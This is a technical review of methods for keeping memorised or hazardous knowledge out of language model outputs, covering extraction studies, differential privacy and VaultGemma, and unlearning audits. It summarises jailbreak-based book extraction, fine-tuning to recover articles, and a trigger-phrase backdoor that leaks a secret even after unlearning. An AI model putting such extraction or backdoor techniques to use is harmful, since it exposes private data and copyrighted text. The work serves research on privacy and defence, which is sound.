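# Formal guarantees and learned refusals as ways to keep knowledge out of language model outputs

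## What can leak, who is trying to get it, and where a developer can intervene

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, adds one of the likelier tokens to the text, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over billions or trillions of tokens, many of them from the web, and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. This turns the model into a chat assistant and teaches it to decline some requests. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and customers do it as well as developers.

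Pretraining does not distinguish general patterns from particular passages. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model with a perfect score on the pretraining objective would have memorised what follows every prefix in the training set. Real models fall far short of that, but they do store some of their training text. A survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, reports that larger models store more of it, and that models are much more likely to store text that occurs many times in the training data.

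### What a developer may want to keep back

The smallest target is a single record, such as one person's phone number. Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised, and confirmed with OpenAI that more than 600 were word-for-word training data. One contained a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, which had appeared in only a few documents as contact information for a software project. Such leaks can also happen without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues found a memorised passage among 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI itself had published.

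A particular text, such as a novel, is a larger target. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given its first few words. Averages hide such cases. That model reproduced only about 0.6% of randomly sampled Books3 passages, yet it had also memorised effectively all of *1984*. It had memorised under 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta.

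Some knowledge, such as how to culture a pathogen, is not contained in any single document. Textbooks, papers and laboratory manuals each contain part of it, and most of what they contain is also ordinary biology. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) mainly distinguish between specific information and general concepts. A developer can find and delete a specific scientific paper before training starts, but has no comparable way to delete a general concept that the model has learned from many sources. Someone also has to decide what the concept includes, which is a policy choice that the training data cannot settle. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the example of bomb-making, where a model could withhold only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too.

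Knowledge may also be harder to remove when it is deeply embedded. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, suggests that a car accident in Palo Alto could be removed from a model fairly cleanly, but that the identity of the US president would be harder to remove because so many other facts refer to it. This is an intuition, not a measured result. If it is right, removing a dangerous laboratory skill while leaving the rest of biology intact would probably be hard.

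### Three levels of access

Most people can only prompt a model, through a product or a programming interface (API), and read its output. The developer controls everything in between, including any filters on the input and output. Large leaks are still possible. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover books from four commercial models by prompting alone (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Counting only long, near-verbatim stretches, their best runs on the first *Harry Potter* book recovered 95.8% of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request. The other two required a jailbreak, a prompt altered to get round a model's refusals. This took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1, which then stopped at the end of the first chapter.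 The book is an extreme case, since most experiments across eleven books in copyright recovered 10% or less.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on them, and the customer can then prompt the altered model. This fine-tuning can undo some of the effects of post-training. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes an experiment in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public API and then obtained pieces of *New York Times* articles. The articles came from OpenAI's earlier training, and the fine-tuning only made them easier to extract. OpenAI has since stopped offering this kind of fine-tuning to new users, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*. A customer's forum post, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning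 availability*, quotes an email giving existing customers until January 6, 2027 to start new training jobs. Other services are expanding, and Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes an API through which customers can apply a full range of fine-tuning methods to their own data.

At the third level, a person has the model's weights, either because the developer published them (an "open-weight" model) or because someone stole them. That person can run the model without the developer's filters, read exact probabilities, choose how the model samples its text, and fine-tune it for as long as they can afford the computing. The developer cannot see any of this or revoke access to the model.

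### Memorisation, extraction and the 50-token standard

Cooper distinguishes memorisation, where a model's weights hold a piece of training data in some form, from extraction, where that data appears in the model's outputs. A model cannot reproduce a long and distinctive passage that it has not memorised, unless the prompt supplies it, but it may have memorised passages that nobody has yet got it to produce. Extraction experiments therefore give a lower bound on how much a model has memorised.

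The usual test takes 100 consecutive tokens of known training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the next 50 (about 37 words) exactly. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used the same length for matches in freely generated text. To choose it, they compared news articles with a large training set compiled before the articles were written. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe.

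Longer passages are less likely to be output exactly because the token probabilities multiply. The chance that a model outputs an exact passage is the chance of its first token, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Even if the model gives every correct token a 90% probability, which is very high for ordinary prose, the chance of getting 50 in a row is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. In the book study, Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted when the exact 50-token continuation had a probability of at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand tries. The tokens must average about 87% each to reach that threshold.

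They then checked the threshold on books that the model could not have memorised, because they were published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In one, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed the threshold, as expected for text that appears all over the web. Every other passage fell short by a factor of at least a trillion. Without this kind of negative control, a reader cannot tell how many of the reported matches are coincidence.

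A 2026 dispute shows how counting shorter matches can overstate extraction. The paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* fine-tuned several commercial and open-weight models and reported that they could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. It counted every run of five or more matching words, pooled over a hundred outputs for each excerpt. Cooper objects that a phrase like "two cups on the table" turns up by chance, and that the prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages, so a capable model could rebuild some phrases from the names and events in them. The paper included no control on books published after training. It did test models fine-tuned on synthetic stories and described their extraction as near zero, but GPT-4o fine-tuned this way still "covered" 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale* by the same measure. Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine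 extraction.

A phone number is far too short for the 50-token rule, so other evidence is needed. Its digits are hard to guess, and a researcher with access to the training data can look the number up there.

A model can complete a passage word for word even if that passage was not in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch, collected passages that it completed word for word, deleted every exact copy from the data and trained a new model. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. Some had near-duplicates that the deletion had missed, others survived in fragments, and a few were predictable, such as counting sequences. With stricter filters, which also removed partial matches, the share dropped to about 1%. The passages were short, with 25 tokens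 of prompt and 25 of continuation, so the 40% is probably higher than the standard test would give. Still, finding and removing exact copies of a text may not be enough to protect it.

### Where each method acts

A developer can intervene at several points in the life of a model. Data filtering removes unwanted documents or tokens before the model learns from them. Differential privacy acts during training and sets a mathematical limit on how much any one protected unit of data can change the result. Machine unlearning changes the weights of a trained model to remove material it has already learned. Trained withholding leaves the material in the weights and teaches the model not to output it, most often by refusing. Companies also put filters around the finished model, but these protect only systems that the company runs.

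In research on unlearning, the forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the data to be kept. In the strict definition that Yoon and colleagues defend, the retain set is all the rest of the training data. The oracle model is what the developer would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different weights. Unlearning is therefore called exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as oracle models. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ, up to a stated tolerance under a stated measure of distance.

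Comparing a model with the oracle is a better test of unlearning than checking whether it refuses to answer. A model that refuses every question about the forget set will score perfectly on a test that penalizes correct answers, although an oracle model might get some of those questions right from other sources. Yoon and colleagues describe a case where refusal removes too little. A developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning data that it had no right to use, and later has to remove that data. Blocking the original questions is easy, but if the data also made the model better at mathematics in general, strict unlearning requires removing that improvement too, unless the oracle model has it anyway.

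The definition is harder to apply to knowledge spread over many sources. Nobody can list every document that contributes to knowing how to culture a pathogen, so there is no exact forget set. The oracle is often unavailable too, because retraining a large model is expensive and, as Liu notes, a language model that has never seen Wikipedia is unlikely to exist. Most work on hazardous knowledge therefore uses a forget set of representative texts, and uses "unlearning" more loosely, for any change that leaves a trained model without certain knowledge. Yoon and colleagues would prefer a different word. They are right that this is a different claim and needs different evidence, but the looser usage is probably too common to change.

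### Guarantees and tests

A formal guarantee is a statement that one can prove from how a procedure works and that holds for every attacker in a stated class, whereas a test covers only the attacks the testers tried. The class might be everyone who can inspect the finished weights, whatever their computing power or methods, including methods not yet invented.

Nasr and colleagues found this difference in the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Under the extraction methods known at the time, it appeared to leak about 50 times less training data than any earlier model. They then found a new attack that made it emit training data 150 times as often, and recovered more than ten thousand training examples for about $200 in fees. The earlier measurement was accurate for the attacks it used, but the weights had held that text all along.

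A guarantee can also be sound and still miss what the developer cares about. Training a model without a certain phone number guarantees that the record did not influence the weights, but the number could still appear in an output. As Cooper and colleagues observe in their paper on unlearning, a model that has learned what phone numbers look like can still generate that one. Tests, by contrast, can measure the outcome the developer worries about. A good test also reports the resources the attack required, which matters because real attackers have limited resources.

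This field's methods and standards of evidence developed largely through work on private records and copyrighted text. Developers now want similar protection against the release of hazardous knowledge and abilities. How much of what researchers learned from the earlier work applies to these newer concerns, and does it apply only to people who prompt the model, or also to people who can fine-tune it or have its weights?

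## Differential privacy and the limit it sets on extraction

Differential privacy (DP) covers every record in a training set, so a developer does not have to know which records are sensitive or how an attacker might try to recover them. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 as a way to publish statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Researchers later adapted it to training neural networks.

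### The definition

The guarantee concerns the training procedure, which must involve chance. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a certain record and the other does not. Let M(D) be the model that training on D happens to produce. Let S be any set of possible models, such as all those that complete "Jane's number is" with the right digits. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every such set,

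Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality has to hold whichever of the two datasets contains the record, so adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from the small allowance δ. An ε of 0.1 permits a factor of about 1.1, an ε of 2 permits about 7.4, and an ε of 8 permits nearly 3,000.

The allowance δ has to be tiny. A procedure that published one record in full, chosen at random from a million, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001. Developers therefore usually set δ to roughly one divided by the number of records, or lower.

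"Record" here means the privacy unit, and guarantees with the same ε can protect very different things depending on that unit. If the unit is a single text sequence, a person whose address appears in twenty sequences has much less protection than the stated ε suggests. If the unit is everything one user wrote, the guarantee covers all twenty sequences together, provided that one user wrote them all.

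### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training computes the model's loss on a batch of examples. The loss is a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Training then computes the gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each weight changed, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. One unusual example can have a very large gradient, and ordinary training does not limit how far that example moves the weights.

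The standard private version is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Each update goes as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch, including each training example with the same small probability.
2. It computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds a fixed limit C. This is clipping.
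3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every entry. The standard deviation of the noise is C times a number called the noise multiplier.
4. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the weights as usual.
5. A separate calculation, the privacy accountant, adds the cost of this update to the running total.

Clipping limits how much one example can contribute to an update, and the noise makes a contribution of that size hard to detect. Without clipping, no fixed amount of noise would be enough, because an example's gradient could be arbitrarily large.

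Accounting makes the method practical. The simplest rule adds up the ε of every update, which over 100,000 updates would give a uselessly large total. The real figure is lower for two reasons. First, any given example is absent from most batches. *Lap2* (2026), a paper on a variant of DP-SGD, notes that the privacy loss from an update falls with the square of the sampling rate, so sampling a tenth as often reduces the loss to about a hundredth. Second, the random noise in different updates partly cancels out. The accountant that Abadi and colleagues devised uses this to show that the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes several later accountants that refine the calculation. In practice, a developer chooses ε and δ first, then uses the accountant to find the smallest amount of noise that achieves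 them.

Google's VaultGemma is a language model trained entirely with DP-SGD. The VaultGemma Team's report, *VaultGemma* (2025), lists 100,000 updates, an average batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The noise on each weight was therefore smaller than the most that one sequence could contribute. That would be weak protection if every sequence took part in every update, but the dataset had 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences. If training drew on all of them, a given sequence had about a one in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch and took part in about four updates.

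### From the guarantee to a limit on extraction

Suppose that a training record contains a secret and that an attacker may submit a list of guesses. Let κ (kappa) be the highest probability with which the attacker could have the secret on the list if the record had never been in the training data. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that after DP training on the record the probability of success is at most

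min( δ + e^ε·κ , 1 − e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − κ) )

The bound follows from the definition of DP. An attack takes a trained model and produces a list of guesses, so its success is one of the outcomes the definition covers. If the record is not in the training data, the attack succeeds with probability at most κ. Adding the record can multiply that probability by at most e^ε and add at most δ, so the probability of success is at most e^ε·κ + δ.

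When κ is large, that figure exceeds 1 and sets no limit, but applying the definition to failure gives a second bound. Write p for the probability of success with the record. Without the record, the attacker fails with probability at least 1 − κ, and by the definition this can be at most e^ε·(1 − p) + δ. Rearranging gives p ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − κ). Both bounds apply, so the smaller one is the limit. It holds on average over the secret's possible values but may not hold for a particular value, because an attacker who always guesses 123456 will be right whenever that is the code.

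The limit holds however the attack works, even for someone who has the weights. Only the length of the final list matters.

Suppose ε = 2, δ = 0, and the secret is a random six-digit code. With one guess, κ is one in a million and the limit is about 7.4 in a million. With 1,000 guesses, κ is 0.001 and the limit is about 0.0074, so an attacker still fails more than 99% of the time. But if the secret is a medical test result that is equally likely to be positive or negative, κ is 0.5 and the limit is about 0.93. The guarantee that protects the code well would therefore allow an attacker to guess the test result correctly up to about 93% of the time.

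DP-SGD may do better than this limit in a particular case, but no better general formula exists. Che and colleagues construct DP procedures that reach the limit exactly. In one of their simulations, with ε = 1, an attacker recovered a secret with a few very likely values 41% of the time and one with about a thousand equally likely values 1% of the time, both consistent with the guarantee.

### Repeated records

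The calculation so far assumes that the secret appears in one privacy unit. If it appears in seven, we must compare with a dataset that lacks all seven, and the simple group rule multiplies ε by the number of copies. An ε of 2 becomes 14, and e^14 is about 1.2 million. For the six-digit code and one guess, e^ε·κ is now more than 1, and the other half of the formula gives a nearly vacuous limit of 0.9999992.

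The simple rule sets the limit higher than necessary. A tighter calculation adds the copies one at a time and applies the whole formula at each step, using the limit from one step as the κ of the next. For the six-digit code this gives a limit of about 0.89 after seven copies, which is still little protection for the code's owner. Che and colleagues use the same stepwise calculation for a related quantity, finding the exact maximum amount by which k copies can raise a model's score on the record. This maximum is always below what the simple rule gives.

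Long random secrets stay protected through more repetitions. At ε = 2, each extra copy can multiply the attacker's chances by 7.4, so seven copies are enough to cancel the million-to-one odds against guessing six digits. A 128-bit cryptographic key would still be practically impossible to guess. But in a real guarantee, δ also grows with repetition. By the conversion that Che and colleagues give, VaultGemma's δ of about one in 9 billion becomes about one in 48,000 after seven copies. At thirteen copies it exceeds 1, and the simple rule no longer limits the attacker's chances for any secret, however long.

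These are worst cases, and real attacks on repeated records have succeeded much less often than the formula allows. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They gave each model the text that came before a secret and checked whether the secret appeared in the output. After ordinary fine-tuning, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B produced 16% of the secrets that appeared five times per pass through the data, and 95% of those that appeared twenty times.

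Clipping without noise was unreliable. In Llama it cut extraction to 39% at twenty copies, but at fifty copies the model produced every secret. In Gemma 3 1B it raised extraction at fifty copies from 62% to 83%. With full DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of 9,600 attempts recovered a secret, even at fifty copies, where the simple group rule gives an ε of 250, too large to set a useful limit. Sampling ten outputs per secret also recovered none.

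The protection lowered accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma 2 2B and from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama. Noor and colleagues tried only two simple ways of prompting, so a more persistent attacker might extract more.

### What later fine-tuning can change

The guarantee of a DP procedure still holds after any further computation on its output, as long as that computation does not depend on the protected data (*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, 2026). This property is called post-processing. The limit on extraction also applies when an attacker fine-tunes the model first, because fine-tuning and then attacking is itself a procedure that starts from the original model and ends with a list of guesses, and the limit covers every such procedure.

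A person who has the weights can fine-tune them for months on unrelated data, and the chance of extracting the six-digit code will still be at most 7.4 in a million. By contrast, the *New York Times* articles that Javier Rando recovered through OpenAI's fine-tuning service were already stored in the model's weights.

The condition about the protected data matters because an attacker who fine-tunes the model on the secret itself puts it back. Related data can help too, because κ includes everything the attacker knows from other sources. Suppose the six-digit code is its owner's date of birth, and the attacker fine-tunes the model on material that shows the code is a birth date. A century has about 36,500 dates, so κ rises from one in a million to one in 36,500, and the limit rises from 7.4 in a million to about 200 in a million. The factor of 7.4 stays the same, and the limit rises only because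 the attacker starts from a better guess.

The guarantee also covers only the data that went through DP training. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without DP, it produced 46% of the secrets they had repeated fifty times, so its private pretraining did little to protect the new data. Ordinary pretraining followed by DP fine-tuning is common because it takes much less compute. As the *VaultGemma* report points out, this leaves the pretraining data as exposed as before, and calling such a model "private" may mislead people about that.

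### VaultGemma

Google released the weights of VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, in September 2025. The model follows the design of Google's Gemma 2 models and was trained on the same mixture of web documents, code and scientific articles. Its differential privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Before training, Google's pipeline cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled better sources more often, so a document could enter the mixture up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. Repeated sequences count as separate units, so the guarantee covers each copy of such a document, and the weaker limits worked out above apply to all the copies together. The guarantee was not designed to cover a person whose details appear on many different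 pages.

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement *VaultGemma*, explain the guarantee informally. They write that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. This is a fair description for a long, arbitrary secret, but too strong for anything guessable, as the medical test shows. They also say that protecting all of a user's data together would be better wherever a developer can tell which data belongs to whom.

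Google ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million samples from across the training data, counting both exact matches and near matches with up to 10% of the tokens changed. It found neither, whereas every earlier Gemma model produced both at detectable rates.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi later got a different result in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. They objected that most passages in a uniform sample probably occur only once, and that models rarely memorise such passages. They instead tested about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which had the same training mixture as VaultGemma but is twice as large. With five tries per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%.

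This does not contradict the guarantee. By the simple group rule, the chance of extracting an unguessable passage that appears in five training sequences is below one in a million. If Google implemented DP-SGD correctly, the completed passages must either have occurred in many more than five sequences or have been partly predictable. Both are likely for text such as software licences. Google has not published the training data, so Diwan and colleagues could not count the copies or confirm that the passages were there.

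They also had no negative control, which *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) requires for any valid claim of extraction, so the 7.6% mixes memorisation with good guessing. The same applies to 200 further prompts that asked for contact details, two of which produced details of real people. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that this is not evidence of memorisation. Still, their main objection to Google's test is sound, because a test on passages that mostly occur once cannot show how the model treats text that occurs often.

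On standard benchmarks, VaultGemma is far behind a recent model of its size and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019:

| Benchmark (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
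| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

### Why models trained with DP are still small

DP-SGD adds noise to every weight, so a larger model receives more noise in total, while clipping holds each example's contribution to the same length. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that in a layer n units wide, the strength of the noise grows with the square root of n while the strength of the useful signal stays constant. Once noise dominates, making a layer a hundred times as wide reduces its signal-to-noise ratio to a tenth.

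The main way to reduce the noise is to use a larger batch. The program adds noise once per batch and then divides by the batch size, so doubling the batch roughly halves the noise in the average gradient. A doubled batch also doubles each example's chance of being included, which weakens the privacy guarantee unless the dataset grows as well. VaultGemma's batches held about 530 million tokens each. Its developers cut the sequence length to 1,024 tokens partly to make batches of that size practical.

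McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-offs between these choices in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise and fitted a function that predicts the loss from model size, number of updates and the ratio of noise to batch size. For a given amount of compute, the best model trained with DP is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary model. Well-chosen settings can cut the compute needed by a factor of 5 to 100. But beyond a certain point, extra compute hardly helps unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε. VaultGemma's developers used a refined version of this function, which predicted the model's final loss to within 1%.

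These experiments used older models that fill in missing words, and none had more than a billion parameters, so how far the results extend is uncertain. VaultGemma still seems to be the largest openly released language model trained with DP from the start. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software library behind VaultGemma, mentions that Google has fine-tuned models of several billion parameters with DP, but VaultGemma is the only pretrained one it names. For language models, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) used GPT-2 models, and Noor and colleagues (November 2026) used VaultGemma when they wanted a privately pretrained model. Companies may have trained larger models with DP without announcing it, but no publicly known DP-pretrained model comes close in size to the models that people now use for serious work.

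### The cost in factual accuracy

The largest gap in the benchmark table is on TriviaQA, where Gemma 3 1B scored more than three times as high as VaultGemma. This effect is expected from a method that limits what a model learns from any one record, since many facts occur in only a few records. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that privately trained models make up false statements when they lack a fact, rather than leaving it out.

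They asked models to write Wikipedia articles from a title, then used another model to split the results into individual claims and check each against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, even though the Wikipedia articles on these topics did not exist when OpenAI trained it, while VaultGemma had probably seen them. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2% and GPT-2 XL scored 27.7%, but most of the AI systems covered had not been invented by 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 XL.

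Fine-tuning with DP had a smaller effect. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including new ones about AI. After fine-tuning without DP, 37.7% of the model's claims on the AI topics were correct. With DP, the figure was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, slightly below the 32.9% measured before any fine-tuning. DP fine-tuning left what GPT-J had learned in its ordinary pretraining more or less intact.

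The automatic checker's verdicts on individual claims often differed from those of human judges, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. But five graduate students who rated a sample of the articles also found that the DP model's claims had less support in the source. The DP models often scored better than the ordinary model on perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, even though they got more facts wrong. A developer who checked only perplexity could easily miss the loss of accuracy.

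Part of the explanation seems to be that DP training flattens a model's predictions. It spreads probability over more possible next tokens, including names and dates that are plausible but wrong. Ramesh and colleagues saw the same thing in a toy model, where adding more noise steadily raised the share of false statements.

They also tested how often a fact has to recur before a DP model learns it, using invented facts such as the capital of a fictional country. With ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it did not learn facts that appeared 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in all. These counts should not be applied to VaultGemma, which has a stricter ε but has clearly learned many facts. It trained with enormous batches on billions of sequences, so it had far less noise relative to the signal. In both cases,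 whether a fact is learned depends on how often it recurs and not on whether it is harmful, which matters for whether DP can withhold a whole topic.

### Why an audit based on loss can miss a leak

Developers for whom DP is impractical often test for memorisation by measuring loss. If a model predicts a training record much better than similar records that were not in its training data, it has probably retained something from that record. This kind of test is called membership inference because it infers whether a record was in the training set. Such tests take little compute and don't require guessing how an attacker would prompt the model.

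However, they do not reliably show what an attacker could recover. Noor and colleagues used three such scores to predict which of their secrets a model would output. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two of the scores reached 0.69 and the third only 0.54. In other runs, that third score had reached above 0.96 at telling training records from new ones. It could detect that a secret had influenced the model, but could barely predict whether anyone could extract it.

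Che and colleagues show that a model can reveal a secret even when a loss test on the source document misses it. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B to output a secret after an unrelated trigger phrase, without training them on the document containing the secret. The trigger recovered the secret at least 98% of the time, while the document's opening words almost never did. A loss test measures the probabilities the model assigns to the document's text, so it does not test how the model responds to the trigger. The standard 50-token extraction test has the same weakness. For secrets of one or two tokens, the best standard audit caught between 8% and 23% while wrongly flagging 5% of other texts. It caught at least 94% of 16-token secrets, because the model had also learned how the later tokens follow from the earlier ones.

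The problem also affects checks of whether a developer has removed information from a model. Che and colleagues ran two unlearning methods until the models appeared, on a standard check, to have forgotten the secret. The trigger still recovered it 81% to 100% of the time.

Only someone who controls the training run, such as a dishonest fine-tuning service, can create a leak this well hidden, so it is a smaller worry for a developer auditing its own honest work. But hidden routes to memorised text also arise by accident. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT used an odd prompt unrelated to the text it recovered.

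Audits can also raise false alarms. Che and colleagues trained a model on a secret so that it gave equal probability to 256 possible versions. A loss test identified the secret perfectly as training data, yet an attacker with 16 guesses found it in only one of 16 trials, the rate expected by chance. A DP guarantee limits both the change in such scores and the chance of extraction, without anyone having to find the right prompt.

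Extraction tests are still useful for auditing DP models because a programming error can invalidate the proof. Auditors usually plant made-up secrets in the training data and try to recover them, which works only if the secrets are hard to guess. In a test on a small model trained at ε = 4, guessing without access to the trained model reproduced 32% of the more predictable planted secrets and none of the 39 least predictable ones. An auditor who recovers a predictable secret may therefore have guessed it rather than extracted it from the model.

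## Why a privacy guarantee does not cover knowledge shared by many documents

Differential privacy is designed to limit what a model can learn from any one record while letting it learn what many records have in common. According to the *VaultGemma* report, differentially private pretraining lets a model learn "general patterns and knowledge about the world" without any single document having too much influence. This can protect a phone number that appears in a single record, but it doesn't stop a model from learning how to culture a pathogen, because that knowledge is spread over thousands of records.

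Researchers use WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of fairly harmless questions, as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its forget set for biology, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used in *Deep Ignorance*, contains 24,453 documents. A web-scale training set probably contains many more on the same subjects.

VaultGemma's settings show why noise cannot hide a topic of that size. Each sequence took part in about four updates, so it could push the weights by at most about 4C, where C is the clipping limit. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.614C per update adds up to about 194C in any given direction over 100,000 updates, which easily hides a push of 4C. But if 24,453 sequences all push in the same direction, they can contribute nearly 98,000C, or about 500 times the noise. This is the extreme case, since real documents agree only partly,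 but their combined push still grows as more of them agree, while the noise stays the same.

### What the extraction limit counts as already known

The limit on extraction depends on κ, the attacker's best chance of success if the record had never been in the training data. Che and colleagues define κ for an attacker who knows everything else in the training set, including any paraphrases of the secret. If thousands of other documents state the same fact, κ is close to 1. With κ = 0.99 and ε = 2, the limit is about 0.999, so the guarantee gives almost no protection against extracting that fact.

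Che and colleagues also calculate how small κ must be for DP to help. At ε = 2 and δ = 0, the guarantee keeps every attacker's success below 10% only if κ is at most about 1.4%. Guessing on a four-option question succeeds 25% of the time, and with κ = 0.25 the guarantee limits an attacker's success only to about 90%. So even when a fact appears in only one document, DP guarantees little about a model's score on a test like WMDP.

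### Group privacy for a whole topic

Group privacy compares the model with one trained without any of the 24,453 documents. Even if each document is short enough to be a single privacy unit, the simple rule multiplies ε by the number of documents, so an ε of 2 becomes 48,906. The bound then allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e^48,906, a number with more than 21,000 digits, so it places no practical limit on how much the documents can affect the model.

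Even with δ = 0, the rule would guarantee that a single guess has less than a 10% chance of success only if the secret contained about 70,560 bits of randomness, or roughly nine kilobytes. The answer to a laboratory question contains far less. Che and colleagues' exact formula gives a tighter limit on how much 24,453 documents can change a model's score, but this does not help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limit differs from 1 only after ten thousand decimal places.

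A developer could try to compensate with a much smaller ε. A total ε of 2 for the whole topic would require an ε of about 0.00008 per document. But DP applies the same ε to every document, so the limit would also hold for any other group of 24,453 documents. The model would learn almost nothing about any subject of that size, whether bioweapons or tax law. Training would also require far more noise than VaultGemma's did.

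### Making the topic one privacy unit

The developer could instead make the whole topic a single privacy unit, so that one ε covers all its documents together. DP-SGD would then have to clip the documents' combined contribution to each update. To do that, the developer needs to know which documents belong to the topic, and a developer who knows that can leave them out of the training data instead.

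Leaving them out satisfies the definition with ε = 0. Write F(D) for the documents that a filter keeps from a dataset D, and let M(D) be the model that results from training on F(D). Let D′ be the same dataset without some documents that the filter would have removed anyway. Then F(D) and F(D′) are identical, so for every set of possible models S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

This is the DP inequality with both ε and δ equal to zero. The training needs no added noise, and the limit on extraction falls to κ. The guarantee still holds after fine-tuning on unrelated data, for the same reason as any other DP guarantee. The loss of accuracy from DP is worth accepting when a developer wants to learn from records as a group while protecting each one. Here the developer wants the model to learn nothing from the group either, so there is no reason to accept that loss.

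The proof assumes that the filter judges each document on its own, using a classifier fixed in advance. Suppose the filter instead removes the 5% of documents with the highest hazard scores. Adding a very hazardous document could then push a borderline one out of the top 5% and back into the training data. The added document would affect the model even though the filter removed it.

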